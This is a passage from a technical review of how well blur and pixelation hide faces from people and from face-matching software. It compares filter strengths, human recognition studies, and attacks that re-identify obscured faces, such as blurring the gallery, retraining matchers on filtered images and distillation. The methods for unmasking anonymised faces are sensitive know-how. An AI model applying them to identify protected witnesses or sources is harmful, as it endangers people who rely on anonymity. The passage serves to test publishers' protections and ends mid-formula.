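| Zhai and colleagues | Kernel size 37, 256-pixel picture | Sigma 0.023 of face width | 0.038 | 51% of contrast at 8 cycles |
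| Zhai and colleagues | Kernel size 81, 256-pixel picture | Sigma 0.049 of face width | 0.081 | 5% of contrast at 8 cycles |
| McPherson and colleagues, FaceScrub | 16-pixel window, 224-pixel picture | 14 blocks | About 8 blocks | Up to 7 cycles |
| McPherson and colleagues, AT&T | 16-pixel window, picture 92 pixels wide | About 6 blocks | About 3 blocks | Up to 3 cycles |
| Hao and colleagues | 35-pixel window, 128-pixel picture | 3 blocks | About 2 blocks | Up to 1.5 cycles |

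The blur with a kernel size of 35 is nearly twice as strong as the one with a kernel size of 37, because its picture is half as wide. It is close in strength to the kernel size of 81 that Zhai and colleagues call heavy. On a portrait with a face 2,000 pixels wide, a kernel size of 81 would leave 82% of the contrast at 16 cycles and hide almost nothing.

The assumed width of the face within the picture matters nearly as much. A sigma of 12.5 leaves 47% of the contrast at 4 cycles per face width if the face fills a 256-pixel picture, but only 12% if the face spans 60% of it. The strength of a study's filter is therefore uncertain when the study reports the size of its pictures but not of the faces in them.

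The same setting can produce different amounts of blur in different programs. PIL, another common image library, takes a "radius" instead of a kernel size, and that radius is roughly sigma. A setting of 21 would give a sigma of about 21 in PIL and 3.5 under the OpenCV rule. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that PIL only approximates a Gaussian, by applying a simpler average three times in each direction and rounding the values after each pass. They also tested an OpenCV blur that weights all neighbours equally. With a kernel size of 81, it spreads the picture about as widely as a Gaussian with a sigma of 23, almost double the sigma of OpenCV's Gaussian blur at that size.

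The label "16 by 16" is also ambiguous. McPherson and colleagues use it for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which leave 14 blocks across a FaceScrub picture, about 6 across an AT&T face and only 2 across the 32-pixel pictures of handwritten digits that they also tested. Other writers use it for a grid of 16 blocks in each direction, whatever the size of the picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues count blocks this way, so their "4 by 4" is a very coarse mosaic of 16 squares. If "4 by 4" instead meant the block size in pixels, a FaceScrub picture would have 56 blocks across and the face would be easily recognisable.

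Programs can also differ in how they fill each block. Hao and colleagues shrank and enlarged pictures with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels. If they used it for both steps, each block shows the colour of one original pixel rather than an average, so a stray highlight could change a whole block.

A publisher can avoid these problems by measuring the mosaic or blur relative to the face. For a mosaic, the measure is the number of blocks from ear to ear. For a blur, it is sigma divided by the width of the face in pixels when the blur is applied. Resizing the picture afterwards doesn't change either figure.

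### How well people recognise faces they know

Journalists often decide whether a face is sufficiently hidden by looking at it. Psychologists at Ghent University objected in *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007) that journalists usually do not know the person in the picture, so they cannot tell whether that person's family or colleagues would recognise the face. Experiments on human viewers support this objection.

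Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring*, pixelated or blurred the faces in short television clips of famous people. Viewers still recognised some of them under both filters, and did better with moving pictures than with static ones. Demanet and colleagues report that viewers of the pixelated faces identified 55% of the famous people with 10 blocks across the face and 78% with 20. Viewers recognised at least 35% even in static pictures with 10 blocks.

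Earlier laboratory work had suggested a much firmer limit. In 1991 the psychologist Talis Bachmann found that recognition fell abruptly once a face had only 15 blocks across. But his pictures showed only the face, with no hair, body, beard or glasses. Published portraits usually contain such clues.

Demanet and colleagues measured how much the clues help. They collected head-and-shoulders photographs of 90 celebrities and 90 unknown people, all on a white background. They pixelated each picture at 20, 14 or 8 blocks from ear to ear and applied the mosaic to the face alone, to the face and hair, or to the whole picture. Thirty-seven volunteers saw each person once, for three seconds, and had to give a name or something equally specific, such as the role an actor had played. The volunteers then looked at the clear photographs so that the researchers could leave out celebrities a volunteer did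 not know.

Over all nine conditions, volunteers identified 55% of the celebrities they knew and wrongly put a name to 8% of the unknown people. No condition prevented recognition completely. At 20 blocks, the area covered by the mosaic made no difference, because volunteers could still recognise the face. At 14 blocks, covering the shoulders and clothes as well as the head reduced recognition. At 8 blocks, covering the hair reduced recognition, and covering the rest reduced it further. With only the face pixelated, volunteers recognised at least 45% of the celebrities, even at the coarsest setting.

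These figures could overstate the danger to an ordinary person, since celebrities have unusually well-known faces and hairstyles. They could also understate it, because a newspaper picture often shows the whole body and comes with a story, and clothes may be more useful for recognising a colleague than a film star. In *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017), thirty-one students saw the faces of ten celebrities and ten fellow students, pixelated at four strengths. The researchers expected pixelation to hide the fellow students less well, but found no difference. The strongest pixelation did not fully prevent recognition, whereas the strongest voice distortion in the same experiment did.

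In *How Little Information Do We Need to Recognize a Face?*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics removed identity cues in another way, by blending several faces into one. People could still identify a face from about an eighth of its identity cues, but blends of ten faces reduced them to guessing. They did better with people they knew personally, and better still when they could look at the original photographs instead of relying on memory. A blend loses different information from a blur, so the one-eighth figure does not convert into a number of pixelation blocks. But the benefit of having the original photographs also applies to an observer with a gallery of clear photographs.

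### How badly people match strangers

Viewers who do not know the person perform far worse. In *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching*, Bindemann, Attard and colleagues (2013) showed 20 students pairs of photographs side by side, one clear and one pixelated, and asked whether both showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Blocks across the face | Correct on pairs of the same person | Correct on pairs of different people |
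|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 90% | 85% |
| 20 | 66% | About 60% |
| 8 | 48% | About 60% |

The two photographs of each person were taken within a few minutes of each other, in the same light and from the same angle, so matching a pixelated news picture to an old profile photograph should be even harder. At 20 blocks, people matching unfamiliar faces already did little better than chance, although viewers could name most of the celebrities in the television clips at that level of pixelation.

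A similar gap appears without any deliberate filter. In 1999, Burton, Wilson and colleagues tested 60 people with footage of university lecturers from a cheap security camera (*Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*). Students whom the lecturers had taught recognised them very accurately. Students from other departments and police officers with an average of 13.5 years of service did very poorly. In a second experiment, with students who knew the lecturers, hiding the body or disrupting the walk lowered recognition slightly, while hiding the head lowered it dramatically. The students had therefore mostly recognised the faces, despite the poor picture.

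*The influence of familiarity on memory for faces and mask wearing* offers the explanation that seeing someone many times, in varied conditions, teaches a viewer how that face changes with light, angle and expression. A new picture of the person then fits what the viewer already knows, even if its quality is poor. With a stranger, the viewer cannot tell whether two pictures differ because of the lighting or because they show different people.

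### Why looking at the picture is a poor test

An editor checking a blurred witness usually doesn't know the person, like the police officers, while the witness's colleagues do, like the taught students. Long experience of handling such pictures doesn't make up for that. If the editor recognises the face, the filter has clearly failed, but if the editor doesn't, that is little evidence that a colleague wouldn't.

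Display size also matters, because a pixelated face can be easier to recognise when it is smaller. When Bindemann and colleagues shrank their 20-block pairs to a quarter of the original size, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on pairs of the same person and by 12 on pairs of different people. Shrinking the pictures further brought no more improvement. In another experiment they shrank only one picture of each pair, and performance was best when the pixelated face was small, whatever the size of the clear one. This is probably because the sharp edges between blocks distract the viewer, and shrinking the picture makes them less visible. Squinting or stepping back has a similar effect. An editor who checks a pixelated face on a large monitor may therefore underestimate how easily a reader could recognise it as a thumbnail on a phone.

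In an early, informal comparison between people and software, McPherson and colleagues blurred the AT&T faces with YouTube's automatic tool. They could not identify any of the blurred faces by sight, but a simple network they had trained on such pictures named the right person out of 40 more than half the time. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the network had been trained on pictures of those 40 people and the researchers presumably had not studied them. It still shows that a blurred picture can retain identifying detail even when the people who blurred it cannot recognise the face.

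The filters that confuse people most may not be the ones that confuse software most. *Evaluating Automated Face Identity-Masking Methods* reports a test of eight ways of masking drivers' faces in low-resolution video, using both human viewers and a neural network. All eight reduced human recognition, six of them to an extremely poor level. The network's pattern of accuracy matched the human pattern in some respects but not in others. A filter used to protect a witness therefore has to pass separate tests with people who know the witness and with face-matching software.

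## First test: an ordinary face matcher

The simplest software test of a filter uses an ordinary face matcher that hasn't been trained on images obscured by that filter. The tester gives it the obscured portrait, compares the resulting embedding with those of clear photographs, and checks whether the right person's photograph scores above the match threshold or ranks first. This takes little skill, so it shows what the least prepared observer with a matcher could do.

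### Why an ordinary matcher can work on a blurred face

Developers train matchers on millions of photographs, mostly from the web, in which many faces are small, out of focus or badly compressed. When the software enlarges a face 30 pixels wide to the standard crop of 112 pixels, the result looks much like a blurred portrait. Training moves the network's representations of such images towards the same centre as those of the person's sharp photographs, so the network has to make some use of coarse features.

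Scaling a large picture down also cancels much of the effect of a blur. If a face 2,000 pixels wide is blurred with a sigma of 20 pixels, it looks soft at full size, but after the software shrinks it to about 112 pixels, sigma is only 1.1 pixels. Shrinking alone would have removed most of the detail that the blur removed.

### Results for blur

In *FDeID-Toolbox*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) ran 17 methods of hiding faces through the same tests, using three ordinary matchers (ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace) and two sets of photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild and AgeDB. AgeDB has 16,516 pictures of 570 people at various ages.

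One measure was the true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs the matcher accepts, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Photographs | Matcher | Clear | Sigma 10 | Sigma 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | ArcFace | 98.37% | 98.33% | 93.50% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | CosFace | 98.33% | 98.47% | 94.60% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | AdaFace | 98.40% | 97.83% | 84.80% |
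| AgeDB | CosFace | 95.62% | 84.03% | 57.65% |
| AgeDB | AdaFace | 93.57% | 83.03% | 30.81% |

On Labeled Faces in the Wild, blurring with a sigma of 10 made almost no difference. On AgeDB, the same blur reduced ArcFace's rate from 95.82% to 86.57%. AgeDB is harder because ageing has already moved a person's embeddings apart, so a smaller shift from blurring can push a true pair's similarity below the threshold.

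The second measure was verification accuracy, the share of all pairs that the matcher classified correctly at a fixed threshold. Guessing would give about 50%. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a sigma of 20 lowered ArcFace's accuracy only from 99.25% to 98.23%, and CosFace's from 99.23% to 98.25%. On AgeDB, CosFace's accuracy fell from 98.05% to 91.50%, and AdaFace's from 97.71% to 89.84%.

AdaFace's two results on AgeDB show how much the threshold matters. With the same blur on the same dataset, it classified nine pairs in ten correctly at one threshold but accepted only three true pairs in ten at a stricter one. Even the lower figure, the best that blur achieved in the table, is poor protection for the warehouse witness. If the same rates held for the 30 workers on shift, a match at the strict threshold would raise the odds that a given worker is the witness from 1 to 29 to

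$$\frac{1}{29} \times \frac{0.3081}{0.001} \approx 10.6$$

or a probability of about 91%. The blur would expose roughly three witnesses in ten to a match that strong.

Wei and colleagues concluded that Gaussian blur preserves too much identity even at a sigma of 20, but the result is hard to apply to another portrait because they do not state the kernel size or the size of the pictures they blurred. Their survey lists the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild as 250 by 250 pixels. If the toolbox blurred them at that size, no face was more than 250 pixels wide, and a sigma of 20 was at least 0.08 of the face width. That would be stronger than the 0.049 that Zhai and colleagues call heavy.

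The kernel size could change that considerably. The toolbox's default kernel is 51 pixels wide, so it ignores everything more than 25 pixels from the centre. With a sigma of 20, this cuts off the outer part of the bell curve, leaving a blur only about as wide as a full Gaussian with a sigma of 13. The blur would then be 0.053 of the width of a 250-pixel face, close to Zhai's setting. A publisher who copied "sigma 20" from the table without knowing the kernel size or the face size could end up with a much weaker blur.

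The same blur did little to hide some personal traits. In a separate test on FairFace, a dataset with labels for sex and ethnicity, an ordinary classifier identified sex correctly for 94.39% of clear faces and 93.55% of faces blurred with a sigma of 20. Its accuracy on seven ethnic categories fell only from 71.99% to 69.33%. Recognition of facial expressions, which Wei and colleagues tested on other photographs, fell much further, from 70.54% to 24.56%. A blurred face can therefore look featureless to a reader and still reveal traits that would narrow a list of suspects.

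### Results for pixelation

The toolbox's mosaic settings are block sizes in pixels, so 16×16 is coarser than 8×8. Consistent with this, the classifier identified sex correctly for 90.48% of faces with 8-pixel blocks and 70.40% with 16-pixel blocks. Its accuracy for ethnicity fell to 17.12% with the coarser mosaic, little better than guessing among seven categories.

Yet the coarser mosaic appears to protect fewer people. Wei and colleagues report a protection success rate, the share of faces that score below the recognition threshold. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, 8-pixel blocks protected 29.35% of faces from ArcFace and 38.36% from CosFace. With 16-pixel blocks, the rates dropped to 21.74% and 10.14%.

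Wei and colleagues attribute the low rates to the complete destruction of facial structure. The two rates for 16-pixel blocks equal 15 and 7 faces out of 69, although the dataset has 13,233 photographs. On AgeDB, the rates were 27.27% for ArcFace and 9.09% for AdaFace, which equal 3 and 1 out of 11. Probably the detector found no face in nearly all the coarse mosaics, and the benchmark scored only the few that remained. The rates for a plain black mask also equal fractions with small denominators.

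The accuracy figures need the same caution. At 16-pixel blocks on AgeDB, ArcFace scored 93.33% and AdaFace 86.67%, although Wei and colleagues describe verification accuracy at this setting as low. These percentages match 14 and 13 correct answers out of 15. If the test was that small, the figures cover only a few unusual faces that were still detected after pixelation, and don't show how well a 16-pixel mosaic hides a typical face.

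Failed detection could easily pass for strong protection in a test like this, even though an observer can mark the face by hand.

### How matching breaks down

Marking the face by hand doesn't guarantee a good match. In a heavily obscured portrait, both people and software may place the eyes several pixels from their true position, which shifts or tilts the whole face in the crop. Small differences in alignment can have large effects. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) cautions that scores can differ by tens of percentage points between papers that align faces differently.

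Even in a well-aligned crop, the filter has removed features that the network relies on. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) mapped which parts of a face activate a matcher. The network relied on skin texture, the areas around the eyes, nose and mouth, and other fine details in sharp pictures, but more on broad shapes in poor ones. The embedding of an obscured portrait therefore reflects different features from the embedding of a clean gallery photograph, even when both show the same person.

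*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) measured how match scores changed when query images were blurred with sigmas from 1 to 5 pixels and searched against a gallery. As the blur increased, scores between photographs of the same person fell, while scores between different people hardly changed. A match fails when the right person's score falls to that of the highest-scoring stranger. With ArcFace at a sigma of 5, false identifications exceeded 1% for both white and African-American women.

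At much higher strengths, the embeddings of obscured faces also move towards each other. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) describes a single large cluster that contains unrecognisable faces of many different people. A tester can find its centre $f_U$ by averaging the embeddings of badly degraded pictures and normalising the result. The recognisability score of a picture with embedding $f$ is then

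$$e = 1 - f_U \cdot f$$

where the product is the cosine similarity from the first section. Pictures near the centre score low. In one public dataset, faces with scores below 0.6 were hard even for human viewers to recognise, while the most recognisable group scored above 0.95.

These two findings are compatible. A portrait that moves into the cluster becomes more similar to other degraded faces, but not necessarily to clear photographs of strangers. Against a gallery of clear photographs, the main effect is that the right person scores low. If the gallery also contains tiny or blurred faces, as a collection from the web would, some strangers may score high because their pictures are equally degraded.

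A picture in the cluster may still contain identity information. In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) found that a matcher trained on clear faces placed many very small, hard-to-recognise faces close to the cluster. They then trained a network to push such faces away from the cluster's centre. The new embeddings separated people better, so the faces had kept usable detail that the original matcher did not extract.

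### Training that allows for image quality

ArcFace's loss applies the same margin to every training picture. A photograph too poor to identify ends up far from the centre for that person and produces a large loss. Training then pushes the network to fit the photograph using whatever features are available, perhaps the background or compression pattern, which makes the embeddings of other pictures worse.

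Kim, Jain and Liu designed AdaFace in 2022 to reduce this problem. AdaFace estimates the quality of a picture from the length of its embedding before normalisation, because clear faces tend to produce longer ones. It compares that length with the average for recent training pictures and converts it into a number $q$, from −1 for a poor picture to 1 for a good one. In the loss, the right person's score becomes

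$$z_t = s\left[\cos(\theta_t - qm) - m(1+q)\right]$$

with the scale $s$, margin $m$ and angle $\theta_t$ as in ArcFace. For the poorest pictures, $q = -1$ and the formula is identical to ArcFace's. At $q = 0$ it becomes the formula for CosFace, which subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle.

The change affects which pictures training concentrates on. Among good photographs, AdaFace emphasises those still far from their centre, since misplacing a clear picture is a mistake worth correcting. Among poor ones, it gives less weight to unrecognisable faces and more to those already close to a match. The network therefore learns from blurry faces that can still be identified without having to memorise those that can't.

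*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) found the expected benefit in determining whether the person in a query image was in the gallery. Blurring the query lowered accuracy sharply for ArcFace and the older FaceNet, but more moderately for AdaFace and TransFace, another recent matcher. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024), AdaFace ranked the wrong person first for only 4.5% of query images of white women that had both blur and sunglasses.

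In the toolbox results, however, AdaFace had the lowest true accept rates under blur on both datasets. This is weak evidence about the effect of the margin, because the networks also differ in other ways. Wei and colleagues used a 100-layer network for ArcFace but a 50-layer one for AdaFace, and ArcFace and CosFace were trained on different collections of photographs. Since the matcher designed for poor pictures may not be the most dangerous one, it is safer to run several and judge the filter by the one that matches best.

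### How few pixels are enough

Research on security cameras and crowd photographs provides more evidence, because a very small face is closely related to a pixelated one. Shrinking a picture by averaging turns each block of the original into one pixel, and pixelation then enlarges that pixel into a square. Shrinking the mosaic until each block is one pixel again reverses the enlargement, so a face 16 blocks across becomes an ordinary low-resolution face 16 pixels wide.

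TinyFace, a standard test set, consists of faces of about that size. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes it as 169,403 naturally small images of 5,139 people, cropped from crowded scenes and averaging 20 by 16 pixels, or about 320 pixels each.

Compact matchers built for phones now identify nearly half of the people in these pictures. In *FaceLiVTv2* (2026), the smallest of four such networks reached a rank-1 rate of 46.1% after fine-tuning, and the best reached 49.6%. The right person was among the first 50 results for 61.7% of queries with the smallest network and 65.0% with the largest. None of the networks restored the faces first. The top-50 figures are more relevant for an observer who can check 50 candidates against a town or an age.

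Larger matchers do even better. In August 2026, *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* reported that a strong matcher, fed small faces directly and with its weights unchanged, far outperformed every compact model in the comparison, including competition entries. Among models of similar size, training on artificially degraded faces helped more than changing the network design or training for longer.

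All the pictures in TinyFace are small, including those in the gallery, so it doesn't test the mismatch between a poor query and a clear gallery that arises when searching for a pixelated portrait. Narayan and Patel describe this mismatch and built their network to handle it. The network sends each patch of a face through two of three specialised parts, and they report that it outperformed earlier matchers on surveillance images. A matcher like this still counts as ordinary here if nobody has trained it on the publisher's filter.

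Studies of police searches do use clear galleries. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) shrank good mugshots to 18 by 18 and 14 by 14 pixels, leaving the eyes about six and five pixels apart. If a face is 14 cm wide with eyes 6.3 cm apart, those spacings make it roughly 13 and 11 pixels wide. The researchers class the 18-by-18 size as moderate degradation, with about the same effect on recognition as a Gaussian blur with a sigma of 4 pixels on the original pictures.

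At a milder setting, search accuracy barely fell. The 2024 study of sunglasses also reduced mugshots to 37 by 37 pixels, and in one of its tests the matcher ranked the wrong person first for only about 0.19% of query images of white women. Even a picture this small can work nearly as well for a matcher as the original.

### Why older studies found almost no matches

Earlier studies, including Hao and colleagues', found that unadapted matchers could identify almost nobody behind strong filters. Much of the gap between that result and the 98% accuracy on blurred faces comes from the difference between the tasks. Guessing is right 50% of the time in verification, but only 0.2% of the time in a closed-set search among 530 people.

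The formula for the rank-1 rate shows how far apart the two results can be. Suppose a filter leaves a matcher so weak that a random stranger outscores the right person once in 100 comparisons. Faced with the right person and one stranger, the matcher would choose correctly 99% of the time. Among 530 people, the chance that the right person outscores everybody else is

$$0.99^{529} \approx 0.005$$

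or half of one percent. The true rate would be higher if some faces survived the filter better than others, but it could still look like failure beside the 99%.

Gallery size alone probably doesn't explain the remaining difference. The 2026 study of mugshots compared galleries labelled as having 2,500 and 12,500 identities, and found that the gallery's composition mattered far less than the quality of the query image.

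The strength of the filter matters more. Hao and colleagues' coarsest mosaic had about three blocks across the face, or nine in all, while an average TinyFace picture has 320 pixels. No advance in ordinary matchers since 2019 makes the two equivalent. A similar comparison isn't possible for blur, because the picture and kernel sizes in the toolbox are unknown.

Matchers have also improved through larger training sets and methods such as AdaFace, so a near-zero match rate from an older network is weak evidence of how a current one would perform. Studies also treat undetected faces differently. Counting each one as a failed match makes a coarse filter look excellent, while dropping them leaves only the easiest faces. Because of such differences, Wei and colleagues reported only results from their own runs.

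A confident match in this test is enough to reject a filter, but a failed match rules out very few attacks, because an observer can shrink the mosaic or switch to another matcher without training anything. Chai and colleagues also showed that a network can learn to separate faces that an ordinary matcher confuses, and Mahloujifar and colleagues found that practical Gaussian blurs can be reversed well enough to break privacy. If a portrait produces no match, the publisher should still test it against an observer who has adapted to the filter.

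## Second test: a matcher trained on obscured faces

An observer who knows which filter was applied to the query image can build a retrained matcher, meaning a face matcher trained on images obscured with the same filter. They apply the blur or mosaic to a public collection of named, clear photographs, which gives them thousands of obscured faces whose identities they know. Training on these faces tunes the network to whatever differences between people survive the filter, and nobody has to work out in advance what those are.

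*A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example of what a test with an ordinary matcher can miss. Suppose a filter cuts each face into square blocks and rearranges them in the same order every time. An ordinary matcher would probably fail, so the filter would appear to protect people very well. But every pixel is still in the picture, and anyone who learns the order can reassemble the face.

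An observer only needs to be able to run the filter, not understand it. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) describes a social media site that hides faces automatically. An observer uploads their own clear photographs and gets the obscured versions back. McPherson and colleagues did much the same with YouTube's blurring tool. They turned the AT&T faces into a video, uploaded it, and trained a network on the blurred frames that came back. The network identified the right person out of 40 in 57.75% of test frames, and the right person was among its top five matches in 85.75%.

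Even so, most researchers have tested only against observers who don't adapt their matcher to anonymised data. Hanisch and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on anonymising faces, voices, gait and other biometric data, and found that only eight trained the recognition system on anonymised data. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) treats the observer as strong because they have a gallery of clear photographs, but it still uses a pre-trained ArcFace as the matcher.

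An observer can use the obscured copies in several ways, which differ mainly in how many photographs of the target they require.

| Method | What the observer trains | Photographs of each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Obscuring the gallery | Nothing | One, obscured like the query |
| Classifying among a fixed list | A network, or a small classifier added to an ordinary matcher | Several, obscured like the query |
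| Recovering the clear embedding | A network, using other people's faces | One, clear |

### Obscuring the gallery

The simplest method is to apply the same filter to the gallery, so that both pictures in each comparison have lost the same detail. In *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2005), Newton, Sweeney and Malin called this parrot recognition, because the observer mimics the filter, and contrasted it with naive recognition, in which the gallery stays clear. Researchers now also use "parrot recognition" for tests that train the matcher itself on obscured faces.

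Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003) had already concluded that software could identify people after their eyes and nose were covered, square blocks of pixels were averaged, or the picture was reduced to pure black and white. Their matcher was Eigenfaces, a 1991 method that describes each face by how far it departs from an average face along a few main patterns of variation, then compares those descriptions.

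In *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (2006), Gross, Sweeney and colleagues automated the attack on pixelation. Their program counted runs of nearly identical pixels across and down the picture and took the most common run length as the block size. It then pixelated every gallery photograph with blocks of that size. The test used 275 people from FERET, a US research collection. Clear pictures of 30% of them were used to train an Eigenfaces matcher, and the rest supplied the gallery and the queries.

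With a clear gallery, the matcher still ranked the right person first for 40% of queries with 8-pixel blocks. With a pixelated gallery, it did better than it had on unaltered photographs at every setting except the coarsest. Although pixelation removes information, it probably helped here because averaging each block smooths out small differences in expression and alignment, which easily cause errors in a matcher as simple as Eigenfaces. A modern network already tolerates such differences, so it may gain less.

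Moving a mosaic's grid by a few pixels changes the block colours, so the observer has to lay the grid over each gallery face in roughly the same position as in the query. They can try several positions and keep the best match.

### Choosing from a fixed list

A classifier keeps the kind of final layer that developers discard after training ArcFace. This layer scores every person on a fixed list, and the classifier picks the person with the highest score. The observer therefore needs photographs of everyone on the list before training begins.

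McPherson and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each filter. They could still download 66,033 of the FaceScrub photographs, showing 530 celebrities. They set aside ten photographs of each person for testing, which left about 115 per person for training. The networks were simple even for 2016 and ran on rented cloud machines.

| Window on a 224-pixel picture | Right person first | Right person in first five |
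|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| 2 pixels | 71.5% | 83.7% |
| 8 pixels | 65.3% | 79.1% |
| 16 pixels | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| Guessing | 0.19% | 0.94% |

A window of 16 pixels leaves about 14 blocks across the picture. It lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 18 percentage points, which means that much of its failure came from the weak network rather than the mosaic. McPherson and colleagues expected a stronger network, or one designed for obscured pictures, to do better.

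On the AT&T faces, eight training photographs per person were enough to pick one of 40 people from a mosaic about six blocks wide. Accuracy was 96.25% with this mosaic, the coarsest tested, which used 16-pixel windows, and 95% without a filter. The test set had 80 pictures, so the difference is a single face.

An attacker can also use an existing matcher without retraining it. In *FairDeFace* (2025), a framework for testing face-hiding methods, the attacker obscures photographs of the suspects, computes embeddings of the obscured images with a matcher such as ArcFace, and trains only a small classifier on those embeddings. This takes far less computation than retraining a network, but the classifier can only use details that the matcher has kept in its embeddings.

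### What knowing the filter is worth

Hao and colleagues measured how much each of their three levels of knowledge helped, using the same 530 celebrities. The table shows the rank-1 rates for VGG19, one of two standard networks they used, by the pictures it was trained on.

| Treatment of a 128-pixel picture | Clear faces only | Other filters | Same filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
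| Gaussian blur, kernel size 35 | 0.7% | 15.2% | 81.1% |
| Mosaic, 15-pixel blocks | 0.4% | 0.8% | 65.1% |
| Mosaic, 35-pixel blocks | 0.4% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Scrambling | 0.2% | 0.4% | 78.4% |
| k-Same, groups of 10 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 5.0% |

The blur looks nearly perfect in the first column but nearly useless in the last, where the trained network identified blurred faces at more than nine-tenths of its rate for clear ones. Scrambling, which randomly flips the signs of the numbers that encode each small patch of a JPEG picture, shows the same reversal. An ordinary matcher identified scrambled faces at a near-zero rate, but this was a very poor measure of how much identifying information remained.

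Knowing the exact filter mattered less for blurred faces than for mosaics. ResNet50, the other network, identified 43.0% of blurred faces after training on mosaics and on median-filtered faces, which look similar to blurred ones. Training on other filters barely helped against coarse mosaics, but this doesn't protect anyone, because an observer can count the blocks to work out which mosaic was used.

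VGG19 still identified the right person 37.3% of the time, and ResNet50 32.3%, when faces were obscured with the coarsest mosaic, about three blocks across. One passage in Hao and colleagues' paper puts both rates above 50%, but their results table has these lower figures, and the VGG19 figure also appears elsewhere in their text. Even 32.3% is about 170 times the rate for guessing, although both models failed to match most of the portraits in this test.

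Hao and colleagues trained their best-informed classifiers on both clear and obscured pictures, because this worked better than training on obscured pictures alone. Hanisch and colleagues later found that the proportion of obscured pictures hardly mattered for most ways of hiding a face. Training with only a quarter of the pictures obscured often worked as well as training with all of them obscured.

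### Comparing obscured faces with clear ones

Hao and colleagues trained matchers with the ArcFace loss because a classifier cannot compare a portrait with a new photograph. They gave the matchers pairs of pictures, one obscured and one clear. This test is the closest to what an observer with a gallery of clear photographs does.

The second test measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair of images of the same person scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of images of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

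| Treatment | VGG19, ordinary | VGG19, retrained | ResNet50, ordinary | ResNet50, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 35 | 0.561 | 0.963 | 0.623 | 0.963 |
| Mosaic, 15-pixel blocks | 0.504 | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.917 |
| Mosaic, 35-pixel blocks | 0.503 | 0.591 | 0.505 | 0.780 |
| k-Same, groups of 10 | 0.528 | 0.648 | 0.519 | 0.662 |

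Retraining closed nearly the whole gap between blurred and clear photographs, with scores of 0.96 for blurred faces and 0.98 for clear ones. A score of 0.98 on clear pairs is modest by current standards, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than the 0.96 itself.

On the coarsest mosaic, ResNet50 could still tell a true pair from a false one almost four times in five, while VGG19 did much worse. Testing only VGG19 would have suggested that little identifying information was left. Hanisch and colleagues similarly found that Eigenfaces did worst of all their systems on clear faces but better than most of the others on blurred ones. A matcher's rank on clear photographs is therefore a poor guide to which one to retrain.

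Hao and colleagues divided each person's photographs between training and testing, so the matchers had trained on other pictures of everybody in the test. The table shows that a matcher can connect an obscured face with a clear one, but it doesn't show how well this works for people whose photographs weren't used in training.

### Why averaging several people resists training

Training made little difference to one family of treatments in Hao and colleagues' results. The original method, k-Same, comes from Newton and colleagues. It sorts a set of faces into groups of at least $k$ similar people and replaces every face in a group with the group's average. The published set then contains at least $k$ identical copies of each average face. Since the copies are identical, no matcher can tell which of them came from which person, and it will name the right one with a probability of at most

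$$\frac{1}{k}$$

This limit applies even to matchers that don't exist yet. Blurs and mosaics provide no such limit, because they process each face separately and don't guarantee that any minimum number of other faces could have produced the same result.

With groups of ten, the limit is 10%. Retraining raised the rank-1 rate from 1.2% to 5.0% for VGG19 and from the same starting point to 6.3% for ResNet50. Two later versions, k-Same-net and UP-GAN, generate an artificial face instead of averaging photographs. Knowing the method barely helped an observer identify those faces, as matchers identified between 8% and 10% of them at every level of knowledge.

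All these rates stayed below 10%, but the proof did not strictly apply because it assumes one photograph per person, and FaceScrub has many. If the same person appears in several groups, an observer may learn something from what the groups' averages have in common, which could explain why retraining helped at all.

### Recovering the clear embedding

The remaining method lets an observer search for people who were not in the training set, using a gallery that stays clear. Guo and colleagues call their version FaceLinkGen. They start with two identical copies of an ArcFace matcher. One copy, the teacher $t$, stays fixed and computes the embedding of a clear photograph $x$. The other, the student $s$, receives the protected version $P(x)$, and training adjusts it until its embedding agrees with the teacher's. The loss is

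$$L_{\text{distill}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(s(P(x)),\, t(x)\bigr)$$

The training loss is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Engineers call this method distillation because one network learns to reproduce another's output. Training requires pairs of clear and protected pictures, but no names.

A single pair can teach the wrong lesson. The embedding of one photograph also reflects its pose, lighting and expression, so the student may learn to copy those instead of the identity. When the aim was to link different photographs, Guo and colleagues therefore took two pictures of each person, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and compared each protected picture with both clear ones. If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the student's embedding of the protected version of $x_i$ and the teacher's embedding of the clear $x_j$, the loss is

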